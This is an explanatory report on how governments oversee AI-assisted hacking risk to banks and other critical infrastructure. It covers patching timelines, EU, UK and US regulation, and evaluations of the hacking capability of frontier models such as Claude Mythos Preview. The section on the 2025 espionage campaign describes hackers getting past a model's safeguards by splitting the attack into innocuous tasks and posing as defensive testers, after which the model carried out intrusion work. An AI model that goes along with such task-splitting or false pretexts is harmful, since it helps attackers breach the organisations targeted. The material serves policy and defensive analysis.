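# Government oversight of AI hacking risk to banks and other critical sectors

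## How AI hacking threatens banks and who is responsible for the risk

Government oversight of AI hacking risk is the effort by finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and security agencies to limit the harm that attackers using artificial intelligence can do to critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as banking, power, water and hospitals. Banks have dealt with hackers for decades, and governments have long had rules and agencies to counter them. The threat changed in April 2026 with the arrival of AI models that find and exploit software flaws faster than skilled people do. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, the American company Anthropic, kept from general release for that reason. Officials in Washington, London and Frankfurt have since had to work out who should do what. The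 main dispute is whether governments can rely on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily or should compel them by law.

### From a software flaw to a loss

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. A large bank always has vulnerabilities because it runs thousands of programs, some decades old and many written by other companies. Suppliers' engineers, independent researchers, criminals, and spies can all find them, either on their own or by using an AI model. To do damage, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is a method or program that uses the flaw to break in. Writing one has traditionally taken an expert's time. Security people call a flaw a zero-day when nobody who could fix it knows about it.

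An attacker who breaks into a network usually starts with a single machine of little value, then collects passwords, looks for administrators' accounts and moves from machine to machine towards the systems that hold customer records or send payments. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025 attackers took 29 minutes on average to start moving through a network they had entered, 65 percent less than a year earlier.

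Once inside a bank's systems, a thief may send fraudulent payments or copy data, while a ransomware gang locks the systems and demands money. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, describes gangs that also destroy backups, so that the victim must pay or rebuild. Sometimes the bank itself turns off a service to stop the intruder from spreading, and customers cannot tell this from an outage the intruder caused.

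Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32 percent of the intrusions that Kutscher describes. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports almost the same share, 31 percent, which put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in that survey's 19 years. Most attackers still got in by other means, such as phoning a help desk and persuading someone to reset a login, so even a bank with perfect software would remain open to attack.

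Repair is the slow part of dealing with a software flaw. The supplier has to write a patch, a software update that removes the flaw, and the bank has to install it. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), bank staff must rule out false alarms, judge how serious a flaw is, find which systems and services contain it, assign the job, make the fix, test it and put it safely into live use. Old technology and large numbers of outside components slow this down. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon data on more than 13,000 organisations reported by the news site CyberScoop. The same organisations had fully repaired only 26 percent of the critical flaws that the US government lists as already in use by attackers, down from 38 percent. The sample covers many industries, and large banks may well do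 better.

### The race between attack and repair

Until a bank fixes a flaw, anyone with an exploit for it can get in, and attackers have been exploiting flaws sooner for years. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks begin before a patch exists.

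How much of this is due to AI is disputed. Verizon says attackers' use of AI has cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Kutscher does not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI, and blames the vast majority on ordinary human and systemic failures. Both sets of data predate Mythos Preview. Attackers therefore seem to have been exploiting flaws faster than organizations could fix them even before frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, became good at this work. Such models now speed up jobs that used to need rare skill, such as reading code for flaws and writing exploits. They can also compare a patched program with the old version to see what the supplier fixed, and check which companies still run the old one. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing threat information, warned in its *Sector Risk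 Advisory* (2026) that a bank's backlog of unrepaired flaws could become "a roadmap for targeted attacks".

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but finding a flaw is only the start of their work. A bank must deal with all the serious flaws, including those in its suppliers' products, because, as the Bank of England points out, an attacker needs only one that was overlooked.

A hypothetical case shows what the timing does. Suppose forty banks use the same program to exchange files with business customers. On day 0 the supplier's engineers discover a flaw in it, and on day 20 they publish a patch. A bank that works at the 43-day median finishes installing it on day 63. An attacker without AI studies the patch, takes 30 days to build an exploit and is ready on day 50, which leaves 13 days to break in. With AI the attacker is ready on day 21 and has 42 days. A bank that follows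 FS-ISAC in aiming for "days, not weeks" might finish in five days, on day 25. (The supplier's 20 days and the attacker's 30 and one are illustrative.)

| When the attacker has a working exploit | Days of exposure if the bank repairs by day 63 | Days of exposure if the bank repairs by day 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 50: works from the patch, without AI | 13 | 0 |
| Day 21: works from the patch, with AI | 42 | 4 |
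| Day 13: found the flaw independently, a week before the patch | 50 | 12 |

Faster repair helps the bank in every row, but it cannot bring the bottom row below seven days because there is no patch to install during that week. A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The median intruder in Kutscher's figures went unnoticed for 14 days, so someone who entered on day 21 might stay until day 35, ten days after the fast bank had closed the hole. Adrian and colleagues therefore emphasize containment, which means dividing a network into sealed parts and limiting what each account can reach, so that one break-in does not open the whole bank.

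In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee judged that patching at the new pace could itself create systemic risk through errors and outages. A faulty update from CrowdStrike had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world in July 2024, with no attacker involved.

### One flaw, many banks

Real banks share many more suppliers than the forty banks in the example do. They rent computing power from the same few cloud companies, run the same operating systems and open-source components, and settle debts with one another through the same central payment systems. Adrian and colleagues argue that AI threatens financial stability mainly through these shared systems. They are less concerned about new kinds of attack than about familiar kinds that reach many institutions within a short time. American officials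 had identified the weak points before Mythos Preview. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* (2025) lists cloud concentration, common software suppliers and a limited number of payment and settlement utilities, which it describes as potential single points of failure.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, considered three scenarios in its July report, offered as indications rather than forecasts. If defenders stay ahead, banks face a lasting burden of patching and come to depend on a few AI companies for their defence. If attackers gain powerful models quickly and firms adapt slowly, known flaws pile up, and suppliers may be unable to help all their clients at once. In the middle scenario, large banks defend themselves well, but problems at a smaller shared supplier or in another sector, such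 as telecoms, still harm the financial system. Attackers might break into the supplier, the supplier might shut down as a precaution, or its customers might all struggle to patch and reconnect at the same time.

An outage can turn into a payments failure because banks rely on money coming in during the day to cover part of what they must send out. If one large bank cannot send payments, others run short and may hold back their own, delaying wages and house purchases. A run on deposits depends more on what customers believe. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Customers who cannot see their balances have a reason to move their money as soon as the service returns, and customers of other banks that use the same supplier have a reason to move theirs sooner. Extra capital, the usual protection against bad loans, does not restart a computer system, and the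 U.S. Treasury counts cyber incidents among the risks that capital cannot resolve. The Treasury also notes that after a bank has cut itself off, other firms have to decide when it is safe to reconnect.

There is little evidence for this last step. Adrian and colleagues cite two outages, one in the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and one in Britain's CHAPS system in 2023, to show that operational problems can spread to core markets. Both outages were technical faults, and neither started a run.

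Britain has responded to the supplier problem by extending financial oversight to the suppliers. The Treasury named Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as the first "critical third parties", with oversight from 13 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) puts the total at nine by 17 November. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee these firms jointly. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). The July designations cover the cloud services Google sells to banks, not the AI models it develops, which somebody could misuse.

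### Who can do what

Government can oversee banks, which must defend themselves against any attacker, or AI developers, whose models an attacker might use. Different institutions have the powers and expertise for these two jobs.

Bank supervisors have the strongest powers. They can examine a bank, order it to correct weaknesses such as slow patching, and penalise it if it does not. In the United States, the Federal Reserve shares this work with state regulators and other federal agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities. In Britain, the Bank of England supervises banks' soundness through the PRA, and the FCA supervises their conduct. None of these bodies has general authority over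 AI developers, so they cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a model.

Finance ministries mostly coordinate. As the lead agency for the financial sector's security, the U.S. Treasury brings together regulators, banks and security agencies, passes on threat information and organises exercises. When the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked who led in Britain, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), replied that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility". He added in a footnote that HM Treasury is the department responsible within government for the sector's resilience.

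Security agencies know the most about attackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian agency for cyber defence, can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it gives private banks non-binding advice and warnings. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, protects the most sensitive government networks and spies on foreign communications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives banks and their supervisors threat intelligence and technical help.

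The NSA and GCHQ are responsible for both spying and defence, and the two jobs can conflict. An agency that discovers a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the supplier, can report it, which helps protect banks that use the product, or keep it secret and use it against a foreign target. Both governments have a formal procedure for choosing. Under the American charter of 2017, officials from several departments, including the Treasury, review each flaw, and the NSA runs the secretariat. Secrecy went badly wrong in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. Within weeks the WannaCry ransomware had used it to disrupt hospitals in England, although Microsoft had already issued a patch. AI arguably weakens the case for secrecy, since an agency that keeps a flaw secret can no longer count on others taking years to find it. But AI could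 also help the agency find more flaws worth keeping secret.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute, in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, test AI developers' new models for hacking and other abilities. Neither has the legal power to stop a release, and their tests are limited as evidence about banks. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended target, as the Bank of England notes.

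Overseeing only AI developers or only banks is not enough. Restricting developers gives banks more time to prepare, though perhaps not much. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strengthening banks' defenses helps against any attacker using any model, but it is slow, and smaller firms are least able to afford it.

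### From promise to law

Governments and companies address this risk with measures that differ greatly in how binding they are, and people often confuse them in public debate. The weakest is the voluntary commitment, a promise that a company can withdraw. One example is an AI developer's "responsible scaling policy", a published promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Adrian and colleagues describe the governance of frontier AI as "largely voluntary and developer-led".

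Guidance is advice from an authority or an industry body, and a firm may ignore it without penalty. The cybersecurity goals that the U.S. Treasury developed with the financial industry are an example.

A supervisory expectation sounds much like guidance but comes from a body with powers over the firm. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and HM Treasury told banks that they should be able to repair flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". They said they meant to reinforce existing expectations, not create new ones. Falling short of such a statement is not in itself illegal, but a bank's supervisor can ask for an explanation and examine the bank more closely. If the shortfall reveals a breach of the underlying rules, the supervisor can issue an order.

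A binding rule is a law with penalties for breaking it. One example is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025.

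## Binding rules for banks and voluntary promises by AI developers before April 2026

When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, banks already worked under detailed security laws, while frontier AI developers worked mostly under voluntary promises. The bank rules apply whatever tools an attacker uses, so supervisors did not need new powers to demand better defences, even though legislators had not written the rules with AI in mind.

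### The European Union's DORA

The EU's DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It concerns operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep vital services running during a disruption or restore them quickly.

A bank that has a computer incident must first judge whether it is "major", using criteria such as the number of customers affected, the length of the outage and the cost. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines. The bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of judging an incident major and within 24 hours of noticing it. If it makes that judgement after the 24 hours have passed, it has four hours from then. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the fuller one. Banks get no extra time at weekends for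 the first notice or the fuller report.

This duty covers only incidents. A bank that discovers a dangerous vulnerability in widely used software may report the threat to its supervisor, but DORA does not require it to. A supervisor can therefore learn of a break-in at one bank within a day and never learn that ten others have the same vulnerability. By January 2028, the Commission must review the choice to keep these reports voluntary.

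Banks must also test every system that supports an important function at least once a year. Supervisors select some firms, mainly those whose failure would do the most damage, for a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years. Hired hackers imitate real attackers against the bank's live systems, and the largest banks must use outside testers. The bank then gives the authorities a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. Three years is a long interval when attackers' tools change every few months, but a supervisor can ask a particular bank to test more often.

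DORA leaves fines for banks to the member states, and DLA Piper's *DORA Penalty Regimes* (2025) shows that the maximum fines vary widely. The maximum for a firm is about €2 million in the Czech Republic and €5 million in Germany, while Italy allows €20 million or 10 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, France had not yet adopted a penalty regime and Spain's was still a draft. Five million euros is little to a large German bank, so the supervisor's power to order repairs and name the bank publicly is probably a stronger deterrent there.

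The act also applies to banks' technology suppliers. Three EU authorities, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they used the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep, then assessed how easily firms could replace each supplier. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported that they designated 19 suppliers. PwC and RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* list IBM, Bloomberg and SAP among them, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

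One of the three authorities acts as "lead overseer" for each critical supplier. It can demand documents, enter premises and recommend changes, including to how the supplier rolls out patches. A supplier that refuses documents or an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover until it complies, for at most six months. For a company with sales of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total.

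The supplier faces no such penalty for rejecting a recommendation. It has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicly name a company whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, bank supervisors can order banks to suspend the service or end the contract. That would hurt the banks as well, so DORA requires supervisors to consider the risk and give banks time to move.

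### Britain's limits on disruption

British rules start from the assumption that services will sometimes fail. Under the PRA's *Operational resilience*, which sets out what the supervisor expects, each bank identifies its important business services and sets an "impact tolerance" for each one, meaning the longest disruption that would not endanger the bank or, if the bank is large enough to affect it, the country's financial stability. The bank must be able to stay within each tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, even when a supplier runs the service. Firms had to comply by 31 March 2025, according to *UK Operational Resilience rules* by Blythe, Phythian-Adams and colleagues.

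This approach suits AI-assisted attacks fairly well. A bank is not allowed to consider the cause or likelihood of a disruption when it sets its tolerance, so it has to plan for the same outage whether a criminal, an AI model or a faulty patch causes it. However, the PRA accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for a bank to miss its tolerance, because improvements take time. A bank that could not keep up with AI-discovered flaws might try to use this as a justification.

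British law sets no limit on the fines. In December 2022 the PRA and the FCA used older, more general rules to fine TSB £48.65 million over a botched 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

The separate British regime for critical suppliers gives regulators stronger formal powers than DORA does, but it bound no supplier for its first 18 months. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) lists powers to make rules for a supplier, investigate it, and direct it in writing to do something or stop doing it, whereas DORA's overseers can only recommend. The British powers apply only to companies that HM Treasury has designated. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) dates the start of the regime to 1 January 2025 and the first designations to July 2026. Between those dates, in October 2025, a cloud outage hit numerous financial firms,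 as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts.

The regime's heaviest sanction may also be hard to use. Part XVIII of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets regulators publicly censure a supplier, and an FCA (2024) legal instrument describes the next step, a ban on serving financial firms. Part XVIII allows a ban only if the regulator is satisfied that it will not threaten financial stability. HM Treasury designates a supplier because disruption to its services could threaten that stability, so it is hard to see how a regulator could quickly ban a large cloud company.

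### American examiners and the 36-hour rule

The United States has no single law like DORA. Its bank regulators rely mainly on examinations under their general duty to keep banks sound. Federal law sets three tiers of civil penalties for each day of a violation, from $5,000 to $1 million before adjustment for inflation. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined Capital One $80 million after a hacker took data on about 100 million people from the bank's cloud storage.

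Until 2022, banks had no general federal duty to tell their regulators promptly about a serious computer incident, as the FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) notes. Since 1 May 2022, they have had to comply with a joint rule from the three federal bank regulators, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021). A bank must notify its regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that a "notification incident" has occurred. This is an incident that has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's services, an important line of business or operations on which US financial stability depends. Suppliers must warn their bank customers as soon as possible about any incident likely to cause a material disruption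 of four hours or more.

The regulators first proposed starting the 36-hour period when a bank "believed in good faith" that such an incident had happened. Commenters, many of them from the industry, wanted a more objective standard, and under the final rule the period starts when the bank determines that an incident has happened. A slow investigation therefore delays the warning under both the American rule and DORA. The American definition also depends on disruption, so a spy who copies files for months without slowing anything down might never trigger the 36-hour rule, although separate guidance covers the theft of customer data.

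### Hospitals, utilities and other sectors

Outside finance, the rules were newer and patchier. The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, transport, health, water, public administration and other sectors, while banks follow DORA instead. Member states had to turn NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but many were late, and in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them.

The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which would make companies report directly to CISA. It became law on 15 March 2022. CISA's final rule was due in autumn 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), but the agency missed that date. It then aimed to finish by September, and a lapse in funding had held up consultation meetings, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting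 rule by September* (2026). *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reported that the rule was still unfinished on 4 September. The reporting duties do not begin until the rule takes effect, so an American water company could suffer a serious break-in without owing CISA a report under the act.

Britain still relied on regulations from 2018. The government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend them to data centres and to companies that run other firms' computer systems.

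| Law | Reports due | Penalty | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours | National maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations | In force, but not in every member state's law |
| CIRCIA (US) | 72 hours for a substantial incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | No set fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court | Act passed, rule unfinished |
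| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 hours | Up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Before Parliament |

### What governments asked of AI developers

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers including help with hacking. They also promised to share information about risks and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. More companies signed later. None faced a penalty under the commitments for breaking them.

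Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures private, so the second figure may understate what they do. But with so little disclosed, outsiders could not check the promise that matters most against model theft by a criminal group or a foreign government.

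President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further. Using the Defense Production Act of 1950, it required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that few if any models had then reached. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which fairly describes what Mythos Preview could do two and a half years later. However, the order only required developers to report on their models, not to get permission before releasing them.

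President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Only cooperation remained at federal level. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That year, it and its British counterpart tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including for hacking skills. The agreements continued under Trump, and CAISI signed new ones in May 2026.

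AI developers had some binding duties by early 2026. The EU's AI Act had imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but gave the state no authority over model releases.

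### The U.S. Treasury's advice to banks

During these years, the U.S. Treasury focused mostly on how banks should use AI safely. It interviewed 42 financial and technology companies for a report that Biden's order had called for. In the report, Treasury announced ten next steps, including a shared vocabulary, better exchange of fraud data and "nutrition labels" showing what data had gone into a supplier's AI system (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024). It also warned that small banks were falling behind large ones in developing their own AI. The report imposed no requirements, and none of the ten steps dealt with how fast banks repair their software.

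Two of those steps led to tools that the Treasury released in February 2026. One is a lexicon of AI terms, and the other adapts a general federal framework for AI risk to finance. The adapted framework has 230 "control objectives", which a bank can select according to how much AI it uses. Both tools came from a partnership of regulators and industry, and American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes the lexicon as optional and not legally binding. Some of the controls, such as a way to shut down an AI system that behaves erratically, would help against intruders. But the framework mainly covers a bank's own use of AI, and two months later outsiders' use of AI was the more urgent problem.

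The department had also lost some of the people it would need. Bloomberg's *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* (2025) reported that departures pushed by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had "decimated" the ranks of the Treasury's cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and that the department had suffered three major hacks in five years. One of them exposed email at the OCC, which holds confidential details of banks' defences. Oversight depends on banks telling the government where they are weak, but two of the largest, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon, responded to the hack by cutting back what they sent the OCC electronically.

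### The espionage campaign of 2025

The main early warning came from a developer. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic wrote that it had detected hackers misusing its Claude Code tool in mid-September. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group; China denied involvement. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, government agencies and financial institutions, and got into a small number of them.

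By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude its instructions. They got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude then scanned networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, and Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

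Several security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont and others objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get models to follow instructions so reliably when models often frustrate ordinary users. Because the hackers had relied largely on existing open-source tools, critics saw the campaign more as faster automation than as a new kind of attack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also had to correct a claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

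These objections weaken the 80 to 90 percent figure, which only Anthropic had the logs to calculate, more than they weaken the basic claim that hackers used a commercial model for much of a real espionage campaign. Banks had reason to take the warning seriously even if they doubted the percentage, because the targets included financial institutions and anyone could pay to use the model.

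## The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, from April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, five months after its report on the espionage campaign. Much of the later argument about government oversight depends on how good the model really was at hacking and how soon others would match it.

### Anthropic's results

The same day, Anthropic's researchers published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. Most of the flaws described concern memory safety: an attacker can make a program read or write memory it should not touch. The researchers concentrated on these partly because critical software is prone to them and a standard tool can automatically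 confirm that they are real. They had not trained the model specifically to hack, and attributed its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The model searched for vulnerabilities with little human help. The researchers gave it a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. It read the code, ran the program to test possible flaws, and either wrote a report or reported that it had found none. A second run of the model filtered out trivial findings. People chose the programs and checked the most serious reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw.

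Mythos Preview improved most on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in writing exploits. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The researchers ran this test without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would probably not have taken over a real user's machine. But in other work, the model combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox. Working over a network and without a password, it also took full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to write an exploit overnight and had a complete one by morning.

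A benchmark in the system card, Anthropic's formal report on the model, shows a smaller gap. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash programs using publicly known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 66.6 percent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Crashing a program is easier than taking control of it, and Opus 4.6 was already fairly good at causing crashes.

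Anthropic said it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. That figure is partly an extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by the day of the announcement, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, and outsiders could not check them. It did publish digital fingerprints of some withheld reports so it can later prove it had them in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprints do not show what the reports contain.

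### Project Glasswing

Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), selected organisations could use Mythos Preview for cyber defence. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorgan was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose the members itself, though it was already discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

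Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and to test their own defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. Members made only a loose commitment to share what they learned, "to the extent they're able".

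Anthropic expected other developers' models to become as capable before long, and wanted the makers of widely used software to fix its flaws first. A bank outside the programme would benefit by installing their patches. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic had worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but say attackers could gain in the short run if developers release such models carelessly.

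Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the programme's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join. On 6 October Anthropic announced a broader scheme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. It covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which block fewer hacking-related requests under the scheme than in their ordinary versions. Glasswing members move to the "Specialized Access" level.

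### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The simpler ones are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests only one or two skills, and a real attack on a company requires many steps in the right order.

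AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It must map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and an attempt earns credit for how far it gets, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

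Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Glasswing prices. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial machinery.

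AISI had tested an early version of the model, and in May it published results for a newer one, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies as the version that Glasswing members received. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so it is less certain which model is better at The Last Ones than that both can complete it.

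Neither network had active defenders or the monitoring tools that companies often have, and the model lost no points for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also did not have to break in. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it was inside.

AISI also measures how fast this ability is growing. It estimates how long an expert would take to complete each task in a set of shorter hacking tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test is now too easy to measure the limit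 of its ability. Experts had timed only some of the tasks, and AISI's estimates for the rest could be too high or too low.

### Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is only a little better than Mythos Preview at hacking, on 9 June. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks built by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 finished 36.7 percent of its runs, against 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's older Gemini 3 Pro finished none.

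OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that OpenAI had reserved the model's strongest defensive features for members of its own restricted programme, Daybreak Trusted Access for Cyber.

The research group Epoch AI combines many such tests into a single score, the Cyber ECI, so that it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported scores of 171 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, six points higher than Mythos Preview. So within about six months of the announcement, two companies had models that scored higher than the one Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic had said in April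 that it would develop safeguards to block the most dangerous requests and test them first on a less capable Opus model.

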